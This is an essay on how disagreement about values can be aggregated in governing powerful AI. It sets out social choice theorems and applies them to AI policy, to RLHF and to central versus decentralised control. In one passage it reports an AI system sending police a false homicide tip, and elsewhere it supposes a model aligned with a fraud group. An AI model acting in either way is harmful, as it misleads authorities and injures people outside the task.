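# Aggregating disagreement about values in the governance of powerful AI

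## Who decides about powerful AI, and what aggregation means

The governance of powerful AI concerns who may build the most capable AI systems, what those systems may do and who can stop them. People disagree about these questions, and some of the disagreement would remain even if they agreed on every fact, because it is about values. For example, some people would accept a degree of danger for faster medical progress, while others would not have anyone build machines more capable than humans, whatever the benefits. Societies make decisions despite such disagreement through elections, markets and constitutions that let institutions check one another, and researchers have recently added methods that combine many people's judgements inside an AI system. The main dispute is whether disagreement about values is itself a reason to spread control over AI among many people or institutions.

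### Who decides in late 2026

A few companies make most of the decisions about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. In a November 2025 interview with *60 Minutes*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, said he was "deeply uncomfortable" that a few companies and a few people make these decisions (CBS News, *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*). Asked who had elected him and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, he replied, "No one. Honestly, no one" (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*). By September 2026, he was calling it "very strange" that a private company builds this technology at all (CBS News, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*). He would accept some form of joint governance by several elected governments, but not control by one, since a single government could abuse the technology as easily as a single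 company could.

Public authorities have so far played a small part in decisions about powerful AI. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes a Congress with many bills in circulation and no clear consensus on which ideas could become law, while individual states pass their own rules. In September 2026 the heads of six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed an accord with President Trump that relies largely on voluntary measures such as internal and external safety audits. Under the accord, no public authority receives reports or can impose sanctions (Görgen, 2026, *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*). The administration has nonetheless asserted power over the companies, even though the system it backs rests on their consent. After Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent Philadelphia police a false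 homicide tip, the administration declared that reporting such incidents was "not optional" for companies, according to VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*.

The companies also set the pace of development. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks and promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable successors. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports both steps, and a pause that OpenAI had imposed on most of its capable models in September. Each company made its own decision, and nothing in the accord would prevent it from reversing that decision.

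Four of Anthropic's seven co-founders can decide a vote on general shareholder matters even if every public investor opposes them. The prospectus for its public share sale gives a single special share 50.1% of those votes, and a majority of the co-founders directs that share, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. But Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* describes a separate trust, intended to have five independent trustees, that elects and removes a majority of the board.

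### Values, facts and interests

Some disagreements about AI are about values. For example, when Altman explained how OpenAI's attitude to strict guardrails differs from Anthropic's, he said the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits and for people's agency. Austin (2026) replies in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that the vast majority of people would reject this tradeoff if they had a say. Even if Altman and Austin agreed on exactly how many people a given model would help and how many it would harm, they could still disagree about whether the help justifies the harm and how much the freedom to use the model is worth.

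A dispute between Amodei and Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, is largely about facts. Coxon told CBS News that self-improving superintelligence, AI that exceeds human intelligence and helps build its own successors, "will be smart enough to kill us". Amodei thinks the chance of disaster is very low if developers build the technology the right way and very high if they build it the wrong way. Both men want to avoid disaster but disagree about how likely it is. Test results, incident records and the companies' past conduct are all relevant to that forecast.

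Plans for sharing AI wealth involve conflicting interests as well as values. VandeHei and Allen describe three such plans. Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares to a new public benefit fund, a stake that would be worth $100 billion if the company were worth $2 trillion. Elon Musk urged Anthropic to give shares directly to the public instead, and he has promised every American child a share of his company SpaceX. Altman has suggested a 5% government stake in OpenAI, held through a sovereign wealth fund. Someone has to define the public good, which requires value judgments. But a charitable fund, a child's savings account and the US Treasury cannot all hold the same share, and even people who agreed completely on what is good for society would have reason to want it for themselves.

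These disputes call for different remedies. A factual dispute calls for inquiry through tests, independent evaluators, and forecasts that someone later scores. A majority cannot make an unsafe model safe, though a vote among well-informed and independent judges may be a good way to estimate whether it is. A conflict of interest calls for bargaining or compensation, and for keeping interested parties from judging their own case. Neither approach settles a disagreement about values. More evidence will not end it, and a person who thinks a practice wrong may regard payment for tolerating it as a bribe, although people with different values can sometimes exchange concessions. Such a disagreement needs a procedure whose result the losing side has reason to accept while still thinking it mistaken. Officials who treat a question of values as technical leave experts to decide something on which they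 have no special standing. If officials instead treat a factual question as a matter of values, they may compromise between a true belief and a false one.

Real positions usually mix values, predictions and interests. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. Amodei objects that the world would lose medical cures, which "doesn't sit right with me", and that other countries, including authoritarian ones, would build the technology anyway. His concern about losing the cures is a value judgment, while his claim about other countries is a prediction. He also has an interest in the answer, because he runs a company in the race to build what Sanders would ban. Anyone who wants to weigh his objection has to separate these parts first.

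### What an aggregation rule is

An aggregation rule is any procedure that turns many people's views or choices into one outcome. In the simplest mathematical version there are *n* people and a set of options. Each person *i* has a ranking *R<sub>i</sub>* of the options, and the rule is a function *f* that assigns one option to every possible list of rankings:

*f*(*R*<sub>1</sub>, *R*<sub>2</sub>, …, *R<sub>n</sub>*) = the chosen option.

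Social choice theory is the mathematical study of aggregation functions and of which conditions they can meet together. Some of these functions also use information beyond rankings, such as how strongly each person feels or how much each would pay.

The same preferences can lead to different decisions under different rules. In an invented example, a hundred people must decide whether a company releases a new model. Sixty mildly oppose the release and would each pay $10 to prevent it. Forty strongly favour it and would each pay $50 to bring it about. A majority vote blocks the release. If the two sides bid against each other, the release goes ahead, because its supporters would pay up to $2,000 and its opponents only $600. If each side has its own council and both councils must consent, the release fails unless they strike a bargain. The forty supporters could pay each opponent $15, for a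 total of $900, and everyone would prefer that result to no release.

Voting is only the most familiar method of aggregation. In a market, people express their choices by buying, selling and declining to buy, and the outcome is a set of prices and products. A columnist at Townhall calls the free market "a different form of democracy" because entrepreneurs learn from it what people want. Markets and elections do both turn many choices into a result, but a market weights those choices by spending, while an election counts each voter equally. In a balance of power, several bodies can each block a measure, so the outcome is whatever none of them will block, and each body's weight depends on what it can stop. Altman's wealth fund, for example, would probably need the approval of Congress, so it can come about only if the company offers the shares and Congress agrees to the scheme.

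Training can also settle disagreements about values, but less visibly. In the common method of reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers show people pairs of answers from a model and record which answer each person prefers. They train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences, and then train the first model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The people comparing answers disagree, but the reward model gives each answer only one score, so the developers' choice of whom to ask and how to treat conflicting replies determines whose opinion prevails. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) model a deployed AI system as a social choice function. They find that collective decisions could be made throughout development, including in the selection of data, the labels, the model's architecture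 and the training objectives. They write that a small number of people now typically make these choices, and that other people's preferences are usually aggregated implicitly or not at all.

These procedures are all aggregation rules, but they may differ in fairness and reliability. Majority voting, for example, can produce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Aggregation is also only part of politics, and Bachmann and colleagues do not want to reduce democratic government to it. Much of the research they review stresses that people's values change with context and deliberation. A rule that adds up people's opinions on a given day does not account for that process.

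### Whose values, and whose power

Discussions of "democratic AI" often conflate two questions that need separate answers. The first is whose values should determine what an AI system helps with, what it refuses and how it treats contested moral subjects. The second is who should have the power to train, sell, alter or switch off the system.

A company can consult the public about a model's values and still keep control of the model, as Anthropic's practice shows. Together with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, Anthropic convened about 1,000 Americans to help revise Claude's constitution, the document meant to serve as the model's moral blueprint. The newsletter Obsolete objects that companies alone decide whether and how to use such input, and likens the exercise to market research. Even if Anthropic consulted every adult on earth and combined their answers by a method nobody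 could fault, so that the model carried everyone's values, four of the seven founders could still carry a shareholder vote. The company would still decide who may use the model, at what price, and what the training of its successor will reward. If the model refused certain orders from its owner, that would limit the owner's power to some extent, but the owner could drop the public's values when training the next model.

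Conversely, a parliament could own an AI system outright and train it on the moral outlook of a small committee.

Bachmann and colleagues draw a similar distinction. They treat alignment, the fitting of a system's behaviour to human values, as one component of collective control, which also covers who takes part at which stage and how far their input affects the result. They place the decision whether to develop a system for a given use ahead of all the technical ones. Obsolete's complaint concerns that earlier decision, because companies ask people how they would adjust the machine and never whether it should exist. Amodei has replied to critics that he constantly argues for governing AI by "legitimate democratic processes". In February 2026 he said that representative governments might have input into Claude's constitution, though not yet, because legislation is so slow. That would affect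 whose values the model carries. In September he raised joint governance by elected governments, which would affect who holds power over the model.

### Central, decentralised and pluralistic control

Under central control, one authority, project or system has the final say over the most powerful AI. Under decentralised control, many actors hold powerful AI and act without one another's permission, as when ten firms may each release whatever they like. Under pluralistic control, several independent bodies that answer to different groups or values each hold part of the power and can check the others. For example, a release might need the consent of a regulator, a court and an elected assembly.

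Open-weight release is the most decentralised arrangement. The developer publishes the model's trained parameters, so anyone with suitable computers can run or modify the model, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

Several competing laboratories also decentralise control, but only among themselves; to everyone else they are a handful of powerful firms. Competition lets customers switch to another firm, but it does not let one laboratory veto another's release. Auditors would move the arrangement towards pluralism, but much less if they could only advise than if they could halt a project. The arrangement may also not be stable. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, puts Anthropic, OpenAI and Google within a few months of one another in capability, but argues that the leading company could gain unprecedented power, particularly if AI sharply accelerates AI research.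 Control could then become centralised without anyone having voted for it or designed it.

How centralised a national project is, in which a government builds the most powerful AI or takes it over, depends on whether we consider one country or several. Within a country, the project is central if the executive has the last word, and pluralistic if courts and the legislature can stop it. Internationally, two rival national projects are decentralised, because neither needs the other's permission. An international body with the final say would be central control on the largest scale, but one whose members each kept a veto, or ran separate parts of the work, would be pluralistic. Amodei's combination of elected governments could be either central or pluralistic.

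How disagreement about values affects these arrangements depends on whether each group can go its own way or one outcome binds everyone. There are five competing views on how to handle it. Supporters of democratic decision want elected governments, referendums or citizens' panels to decide, because everyone who must live under a decision has an equal claim to a say in it. Supporters of markets and bargaining would let people buy, build, refuse and trade, so that each person can give up what matters less to them in return for what matters more. Pluralists would divide power among many institutions, so that no single set of values can take over and institutions can check one another's mistakes. Others would combine many people's values inside one AI system and let it weigh their claims case by case. Advocates of central control argue that some dangers make it unsafe to have many independent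 actors, and that one authority must have the final say even while people disagree about the values it should serve.

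## What the theorems of social choice prove

A majority vote can fail to settle a question even when every voter has clear and consistent preferences. Suppose a country must choose one policy for AI models above a certain level of capability. It can ban such models, let developers build them under licence, or leave developers free to build them as they please. In this invented electorate, no option has a majority of first choices:

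| Share of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | ban | licence | free |
| 33% | licence | free | ban |
| 32% | free | ban | licence |

The 32% might put the middle policy last because they think licensing would leave the technology with a few well-connected firms, and that it would be better for nobody to have it than for only those firms to have it.

When the voters compare the options two at a time, ban beats licence by 67% to 33%, licence beats free by 68% to 32%, and free beats ban by 65% to 35%. The Marquis de Condorcet described this pattern, called a majority cycle, in 1785. Whichever policy the country adopts, about two thirds of its voters would prefer one particular alternative.

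The option that enters the voting last then always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes chooses the policy. If parliament first puts ban against licence, ban wins and then loses to free. If it starts with licence against free, licence wins and then loses to ban. If it starts with free against ban, free wins and then loses to licence.

Other voting methods would at least produce a winner that does not depend on an agenda. If each voter names one favourite, ban wins with 35%. An instant runoff removes the option with the fewest first places and transfers its votes to those voters' next choices, so free drops out and ban wins with 67%. The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place. For every hundred voters, ban gets 102 points, licence 101 and free 97. All three methods choose ban, although 65% of voters prefer free to ban.

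The methods can also produce different winners from the same votes. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters and three options. The Borda count, instant runoff and ranked pairs (which discards the narrowest majority in a cycle) each put a different option first.

### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow took a more general approach in 1951. Instead of examining methods one at a time, he listed conditions that a reasonable method might have to meet and proved that no method meets them all. The methods he studied take everyone's ranking of the options and return one social ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives the conditions in their now standard form:

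- Unrestricted domain: the method works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone prefers one option to another, the social ranking puts it higher.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the social ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two against each other.
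- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose every strict preference becomes society's, whatever everyone else prefers.

Arrow proved that no method meets all five conditions when there are three or more options. Pairwise majority voting fails only the social ordering condition. The Borda count always yields a ranking but violates independence. If the 35% who want a ban moved licence from second place to last, free would rise from 97 points to 132 and overtake ban, even though nobody had changed how they ranked free against ban.

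One proof shows that the other conditions concentrate power in ever smaller groups. A group is decisive if society always adopts its members' shared preference between any two options. If a group prevails on one pair of options when everyone else disagrees, it is decisive. To see why, suppose a group's preference for ban over licence prevails even when everyone outside the group prefers licence. Now let the members rank ban, licence, free, while everyone else puts licence first and ranks ban and free in any order. The social ranking puts ban above licence, because the group prevails on that pair, and licence above free, because everyone prefers licence to free. It must therefore put ban above free. Outsiders may rank ban and free either way, so by independence the group's preference for ban over free always prevails. Similar arguments cover the remaining pairs.

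The rest of the proof splits a decisive group in two, which the ban, licence and free example can illustrate. Suppose the 35% and the 33% together are decisive. Both prefer licence to free, so the social ranking puts licence above free. If it also puts ban above free, the 35% have prevailed against everyone else, and so are decisive by themselves. If it doesn't, free is at least level with ban, and since licence is above free, licence is above ban. Only the 33% prefer licence to ban, so they have prevailed against everyone else and are decisive by themselves. Either way, a smaller group is decisive. The whole electorate is decisive by the Pareto condition, and because the number of voters is finite, repeated splitting ends with one decisive person, a dictator.

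Arrow's theorem rules out a combination of five conditions, which he himself called value judgements. It does not imply that every vote ends in a cycle or that all methods are equally bad. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, the political scientist William Riker drew a much stronger conclusion and read the theorem as a mathematical proof that populist democracy is impossible. The usual reply is that nobody should insist on all five conditions at once, and most theorists would give up independence first. Conitzer and colleagues take the need to relax independence to be the general lesson of later research on rankings, because the other ways of relaxing the conditions lead to dictators, oligarchies or individual vetoes. There is also a direct argument against independence. In the American presidential election of 2000, it would have excluded voters'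 opinions of Ralph Nader from any comparison of George W. Bush with Al Gore, although Nader was on the ballot and those opinions might well have been informative.

Relaxing social ordering is less promising. Suppose ties need not be transitive but strict social preferences must be, so that if society prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C. The philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that the only methods this adds are what he called liberum veto oligarchies. In these, society prefers A to B whenever every member of some group does, and any member of the group who prefers A to B can stop society from preferring B to A. If each of the three blocs in the example had a representative with such a veto, no policy would rank above any other, and the existing policy would probably continue. Arrangements in which several institutions can each veto changes to AI policy have much the same structure.

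### Strategic voting and personal rights

Arrow's theorem takes people's rankings as given, but voters may have reason to misreport them. If everyone in the example votes for a single favourite, ban wins, which is the worst result for the 33% who prefer licence. If they voted instead for their second choice, free, it would get 65% and defeat ban. The 35% who prefer ban might foresee this and vote for licence to stop free from winning.

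Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite separately proved in the 1970s that such opportunities are almost unavoidable. Their theorem concerns methods that pick one winner from people's rankings without using chance. If at least three options can win and people may have any preferences, the method is either a dictatorship or open to manipulation, meaning that in some situation a single voter does better by misreporting. Such situations may be rare, and voters need good information about one another to exploit them. Still, the design of a poll or vote on AI policy cannot by itself guarantee honest answers.

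Another theorem, which Amartya Sen published in 1970, concerns personal rights. Sen assumed only that at least two people each have the final say over one pair of options that differ in some matter private to that person. He proved that no method can respect these rights, respect unanimous preferences and handle every combination of individual rankings.

Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on learning from human preferences, works through the standard example. Prude and Lewd have one copy of a controversial book. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. Prude has the right to decide whether he reads the book or nobody does, so "nobody reads it" ranks above "Prude reads it". Lewd has the same right over his own reading, so "Lewd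 reads it" ranks above "nobody reads it". But both men would rather Prude read it than Lewd, so "Prude reads it" ranks above "Lewd reads it", which completes a cycle. If each man exercises his right, Lewd reads the book, even though both would have preferred that Prude read it.

The trouble arises because each man cares about what the other reads. Stanford calls such preferences nosy and finds them throughout AI, such as not wanting others to see instructions for making bombs, wanting other people's personal data kept private, and caring whether AI systems deceive people. A society could restore consistency by putting rights above unanimous preferences, by letting people waive their rights by agreement, or by ignoring nosy preferences. Ignoring a preference about who reads a novel is reasonable, but it would be reckless to ignore someone's preference that strangers not learn to make a bomb.

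### Panels that contradict themselves

Aggregation can also go wrong when people are judging facts. Suppose a three-member panel advises a company on whether to deploy a model, and all three members accept that the company should deploy it only if it is both safe and beneficial.

| | Is it safe? | Is it beneficial? | Deploy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | yes | yes | yes |
| Member B | yes | no | no |
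| Member C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each member's judgements are consistent, but different majorities find the model safe, find it beneficial, and vote against deployment. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Disagreement about values may explain why the members differ over "beneficial", but they could differ over "safe" only because they read the test results differently, so even a panel whose members shared all their values could contradict itself in this way.

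List and Pettit (2001), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that changing the required majority would not solve the problem. Their theorem shows that, for logically connected propositions like the three above, no procedure can accept every consistent combination of individual judgements, count all members equally, decide each proposition by the same method from the judgements on that proposition alone, and always reach a complete and consistent set of conclusions.

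In practice, panels avoid this inconsistency by giving some propositions priority. If the panel votes only on safety and benefit and deduces the rest, the company deploys the model, but if it votes only on deployment, the company does not. Whoever writes the panel's rules can therefore determine its advice, much as the person who sets the agenda can in a majority cycle. When the panel votes on safety and benefit, members also have a reason to misreport their views. Member B thinks the model is safe but opposes deployment, and could prevent it by voting that the model is unsafe. This would also leave a false record of what the panel believed about safety.

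*A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) shows that majority voting by an odd number of members cannot produce such a contradiction if the members can be arranged from left to right so that, on every proposition, those who accept it all stand on one side of those who reject it. Members A, B and C cannot be arranged in this way. A panel whose members differed only in how cautious they were could be, but it might also overlook what a more varied panel would notice.

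### Single-peaked preferences

A similar restriction on preferences removes majority cycles. Voters' preferences are single-peaked if the options can be put in one order, such as from strictest to loosest, so that each voter has a favourite and likes options less the further they lie from it on either side. In 1948 Duncan Black proved that if an odd number of voters have such preferences, majority votes between pairs of options always produce a ranking. The top option is the favourite of the median voter, the one in the middle when voters are lined up by their favourites.

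The example has no such winner because of the 32%, who rank both extremes above the middle when the options are ordered ban, licence, free. No other order makes the preferences single-peaked either, because that would require a middle option that nobody ranks last, and each of the three options is ranked last by some group. Morreau (2014), in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, points out that Condorcet's original example has the same feature.

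If the 32% instead saw a licence as a compromise and ranked free, licence, ban, then licence would beat ban by 65% to 35% and free by 68% to 32%. Licence would still beat both if only some of them switched, as long as they made up more than 17 of those 32 percentage points, so the cycle can disappear well before everyone's preferences are single-peaked. A 2013 study by Christian List and co-authors, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, offers evidence that deliberation sometimes moves a group's preferences towards being single-peaked.

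When preferences are single-peaked, choosing the median of voters' reported favourites also gives no voter a reason to misreport. But the median rule works only if people disagree about one thing. In disputes over AI policy, people may care about accidents, the power of large companies and the pace of medical research, and a policy in the middle on one of these can be extreme on another. The person who thinks licences entrench monopolies is using a different scale, not misunderstanding the one from strict to loose. The median rule also ignores how strongly people feel. A small majority with a mild preference for licensing would prevail over a large minority who thought that any such model endangered their lives.

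### Strength of preference

Cardinal information, which records how much people prefer one option to another, can also remove the cycle. Suppose each voter scores the options from 0 to 100. The 35% give ban 100, licence 60 and free 0. The 33% give licence 100, free 50 and ban 0. The 32% give free 100, ban 10 and licence 0. For every hundred voters, licence scores 5,400, free 4,850 and ban 3,820, and such totals cannot form a cycle.

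The totals mean something only if a point represents the same strength of feeling for everyone. If the 32% care twice as much about the whole matter as the others, their scores should count double, and free wins with 8,050. If instead the 35% care three times as much as everyone else, ban wins with 10,820. Neither case changes anyone's ranking or their view of how the gaps between the options compare. Sen proved in 1970 that cardinal information does not avoid Arrow's result unless strengths of preference can also be compared between people. Arrow had left such information out because he thought the comparison made no sense.

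The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding up utilities. His theorem of 1955 concerns choices under uncertainty. It assumes that each person ranks gambles by their expected utility, the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, and that society ranks gambles in the same way. It also assumes that society is indifferent between two gambles whenever every individual is. Society's utility *W* must then be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, apart from a constant:

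*W* = *w*<sub>1</sub>*U*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*U*<sub>2</sub> + … + *w<sub>n</sub>U<sub>n</sub>*.

The assumption about indifference means *W* can depend only on the individual utilities. Since *W* and each *U<sub>i</sub>* average over probabilities in the same way, the dependence must be linear. If society also prefers any change that benefits someone and harms nobody, the weights can all be positive.

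Harsanyi's theorem implies that social welfare is a weighted sum of individual utilities, but it does not determine the weights. Someone still has to decide how much one person's utility counts against another's, a comparison Arrow rejected. The theorem also assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities to outcomes. People who disagree about powerful AI often disagree about the chance of catastrophe as well as about what they would risk, so the theorem does not apply directly to their dispute. Some people also reject the assumption that society should rank gambles by expected utility. If two patients need the only dose of a drug and would benefit equally, a sum with equal weights gives no reason to toss a coin rather than hand the dose to one of them, although most people would find the coin toss fairer.

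*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) applies the weighted sum to AI training. It describes a family of training protocols that maximise total utility subject to limits on the harm to any person or group, and illustrates them with people's actual preferences about kidney allocation, food charity, chatbot answers and trolley problems. The limits protect people who would be sacrificed if only the total mattered, but people with different values will disagree about where to set them.

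Aggregating grades requires less information than aggregating utilities. Each voter describes every option as, for example, good, acceptable or terrible, and the option with the highest median grade wins. With an odd number of voters, this rule meets all five of Arrow's conditions, restated for grades instead of rankings. But the voters have to mean roughly the same thing by each word. If one person's "acceptable" is another's "terrible", the grades may carry no more information than rankings, and then a close relative of Arrow's impossibility theorem applies.

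Voters can also exaggerate their scores or utilities. *Strategy-Proofness, IIA, and Majority Rule* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 2020) shows that voting rules which use cardinal information cannot be proof against strategic voting. In the example, licence wins if everyone scores honestly, but it is the last choice of the 32% who most favour unrestricted development. If they raised their score for ban, their second choice, from 10 to 100, ban would win with 6,700 points.

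### Lotteries over options

Another way around the theorems is to use a lottery. The simplest method draws one voter at random and adopts that person's first choice, which gives ban a 35% chance, licence 33% and free 32%. Nobody gains by misreporting, because a voter's answer matters only if that voter is drawn. Unanimity also holds, since an option that everyone ranks first is certain to win. But a compromise that everyone ranks second has no chance of winning.

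A subtler lottery uses the sizes of the majorities. In the example, it gives ban a 36% chance, licence 30% and free 34%. With these odds, no option beats the lottery on average. For example, if people voted between ban and an option drawn by the lottery, ban's average lead would be zero, because its wins over licence would cancel its losses to free.

Lotteries suit some decisions about AI much better than others. Conitzer and colleagues point out that language models already choose their replies partly at random, and that always giving the same answer to a controversial question might be unfair. A model that varied its answers would express different viewpoints in different replies, and anyone who disliked one answer could ask again. But a country decides whether to permit the most powerful models only once, or a few times at most. A lottery would give each bloc a fair chance beforehand,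 but afterwards everyone would live under one policy, possibly one that two thirds of them would have voted to replace. If the lottery picked free, nobody could recall models that developers had already published.

### Does impossibility favour decentralised control?

None of these theorems compares central with decentralised control. Arguing from "no rule is perfect" to "control should be decentralised" requires a further premise, either that decentralised control does better by the same standards or that it does not aggregate preferences. Without that premise, the theorems are equally an objection to every alternative. *Representative Social Choice* (2024), which studies how to aggregate a population's preferences from a finite sample, treats impossibility results as a guide to trade-offs that developers should manage explicitly. Read this way, the results are a reason to choose a rule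 carefully, whether control is central or decentralised.

Mishra (2023) makes a version of the argument for decentralisation in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*. He applies the theorems of Arrow and Sen to training models by reinforcement learning from human feedback, treating the people who compare answers as voters. He concludes from Arrow's theorem that no unique democratic rule exists for combining their judgements, so developers should publish the rule they use. He concludes from Sen's theorem that no model trained by democratic methods can respect the private ethical preferences of all its users. He recommends a family of models, each aligned with a particular group or task, rather than one model aligned with everyone.

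The advice to publish the rule is sensible, since two companies could train different models from the same judgements. Mishra also notes that Arrow's ban on dictators is a weak requirement, because a rule that gave all the power to two of the people comparing answers would satisfy it. But his illustration of Sen's theorem does not show a conflict. Two people rank three statements about a political party: that it is fascist, that it is not, and that the matter is complicated. From most to least preferred, the first person's ranking is "complicated", "fascist", "not fascist", and the second person's is "not fascist", "complicated", "fascist". Using the second person's ranking as the social ranking respects both of the rights that Mishra assigns and the one preference the two people share, for "complicated" over "fascist". Sen's theorem still holds, but the case for narrower models needs a better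 example.

The theorems also apply to smaller groups. Arrow's holds for as few as two people choosing among three options. Narrower models help only if the people in each group agree more than the population does, which is an empirical question. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, think smaller groups generally do agree more, which supports Mishra on this point. They also identify the main difficulty with relying on narrow models, which is that a system can pursue its operator's goals (direct alignment) without taking account of everyone it affects (social alignment). A model built for a group that wanted help with fraud could be perfectly aligned with that group and harm everybody else. Someone would still have to decide which groups may have which models, and that decision would bind every group.

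Korinek and Balwit conclude from Arrow's theorem only that AI systems cannot follow a complete social ranking. They propose that systems follow the part of the ranking that people agree on. For instance, almost everyone agrees that saving lives is good. Where people disagree, society can leave a choice to individuals, protect certain rights, or use its political institutions to settle the conflict. This answers the claim that alignment with society is impossible, because a system can obey the instructions it has without having one for every case.

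In the example, the voters do not agree unanimously on any pair of options, so requiring unanimity gives no guidance. If agreement instead means a majority of more than two thirds, ban ranks above licence and licence above free, but the 65% majority for free over ban falls short. Although this threshold always prevents a cycle among three options, here the resulting chain puts ban above free, against the wishes of 65% of voters. With more options, the threshold has to be higher to rule out cycles, and fewer comparisons will reach it. Partial agreement would still exclude some policies, such as releasing a model that everybody believed would kill its users, but it does not settle the choice between a ban, a licence and free development, where people disagree.

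Sen's theorem is also a problem for the appeal to rights, because the rights of several people can conflict with what all of them prefer. Reddy points this out in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence with Human Values*, a student essay that compares the two papers. A society may decide that a right to choose is worth keeping even when using it leads to a result that everyone likes less, but it then gives up the unanimity condition.

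Decentralised control does not avoid aggregation either. Suppose ten laboratories can each publish a powerful model without anyone's permission. Whether such models become public is still a function of preferences, but only the laboratories' preferences, because publication happens if at least one of them wants it. Nobody else has a say, so the preference of the 68% of voters in the electorate above who favour licensing over free development has no effect.

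Gibbard proved a broader version of the theorem on strategic voting that covers such cases. It applies to any procedure in which people's actions together determine the outcome, with or without ballots. If at least three outcomes are possible and people may have any preferences, either one participant dictates the outcome or someone's best action sometimes depends on what the others will do. A race between laboratories fits this description. Each might prefer to wait if its rivals waited, and hurry if it expected them to hurry. If they all hurry, they may all like the result less than a joint delay, just as Prude and Lewd both do worse when each exercises his right. Sometimes either outcome is possible, and expectations or accidents decide between them. The distribution of money, chips and staff determines who takes part.

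A better reply from supporters of decentralisation is that it can sometimes remove the need for a common outcome. If each household chooses how its own AI assistant talks, and nobody is affected by or cares about the neighbours' choices, every household can have its favourite. This depends on what people want and how their choices affect one another, and it fails if they must divide something scarce. When three selfish parties share a fixed stock of computing chips, any division would lose a majority vote to another that took chips from one party and gave them to the other two. Decentralisation also fails to remove the conflict over whether to ban, license or freely allow development, because voters care about what other people build, and a sufficiently dangerous model would affect those who wanted a ban as much as those who did not.

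## The case for democratic decision

When one policy on powerful AI has to bind everyone, supporters of democratic decision want everyone to have an equal say in it. An engineer may know better than a nurse how likely a model is to fail, but not how much danger is worth accepting to get a cure sooner. If neither has special standing on that question, anyone who claims more votes than the others owes them a reason they could accept, and owning the chips is not such a reason. In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) applies this reasoning to the constitutions that companies write for their models. He argues that whoever shapes a constitution shapes the model, and that the general public ought to have some role because it will live with the consequences.

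Elections also give officials a reason to listen, since voters can remove them. A minister who licensed a harmful model would have to defend the decision at the next election, but the public cannot vote out a company's founders. *Building Political Superintelligence* makes a similar complaint about these constitutions, that the company interprets and enforces the document itself and can rewrite it whenever it likes. The essay also cites a study by Snyder and Strömberg, who found that where American newspapers covered politics more intensively, voters knew more about their candidates and legislators worked harder. Accountability therefore depends on voters finding out what officials do, which is harder when the officials are supervising work inside private companies.

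A fair procedure may also persuade the losing side to accept a result it thinks mistaken, because its votes counted as much as anyone's and it can try again. Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, argues that consulting the public rebuilds trust. He cites Taiwan's former digital minister, Audrey Tang, who credits new methods of consultation with helping to raise citizens' trust from 9% in 2014 to 70% in 2020. This is weak evidence, since it comes from the minister responsible and the presidency changed hands in between. The argument from acceptance is also weaker for irreversible decisions, such as publishing a model's parameters, because the losing side cannot campaign to undo them.

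### May's theorem

The mathematician Kenneth May gave the appeal to equality a precise form in 1952. Suppose voters must either permit or forbid the release of a model, and each may vote for either option or abstain. May considered rules that return a winner or a tie for every possible set of votes, and he imposed three conditions:

- Anonymity: the result does not depend on who cast which vote.
- Neutrality: the rule treats the two options alike, so if every voter switched sides, the result would switch too.
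- Positive responsiveness: if an option is winning or level, and one voter moves towards it while nobody else changes, that option wins.

Simple majority voting is the only rule that meets all three conditions. Anonymity means that only the number of votes on each side matters. If 40 people vote to permit the release and 40 to forbid it, neutrality requires a tie, because switching every vote leaves the numbers unchanged. If someone who had abstained then votes to permit the release, positive responsiveness requires that option to win, and further votes in its favour keep it ahead.

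The theorem covers only two options, so someone has to narrow the choice to two before it applies. With three or more, majority preferences may form a cycle. The theorem also does not account for how strongly people feel, and it assumes the list of voters is already settled.

Neutrality between options is open to dispute when only one of them is reversible. Requiring a two-thirds majority to release a model would violate neutrality, because it would favour forbidding release. But voters can reconsider a refusal later, whereas they cannot undo the publication of a model's parameters, so someone who believes in political equality could still prefer the two-thirds rule. Many constitutions likewise require a supermajority for amendments.

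### The jury theorem

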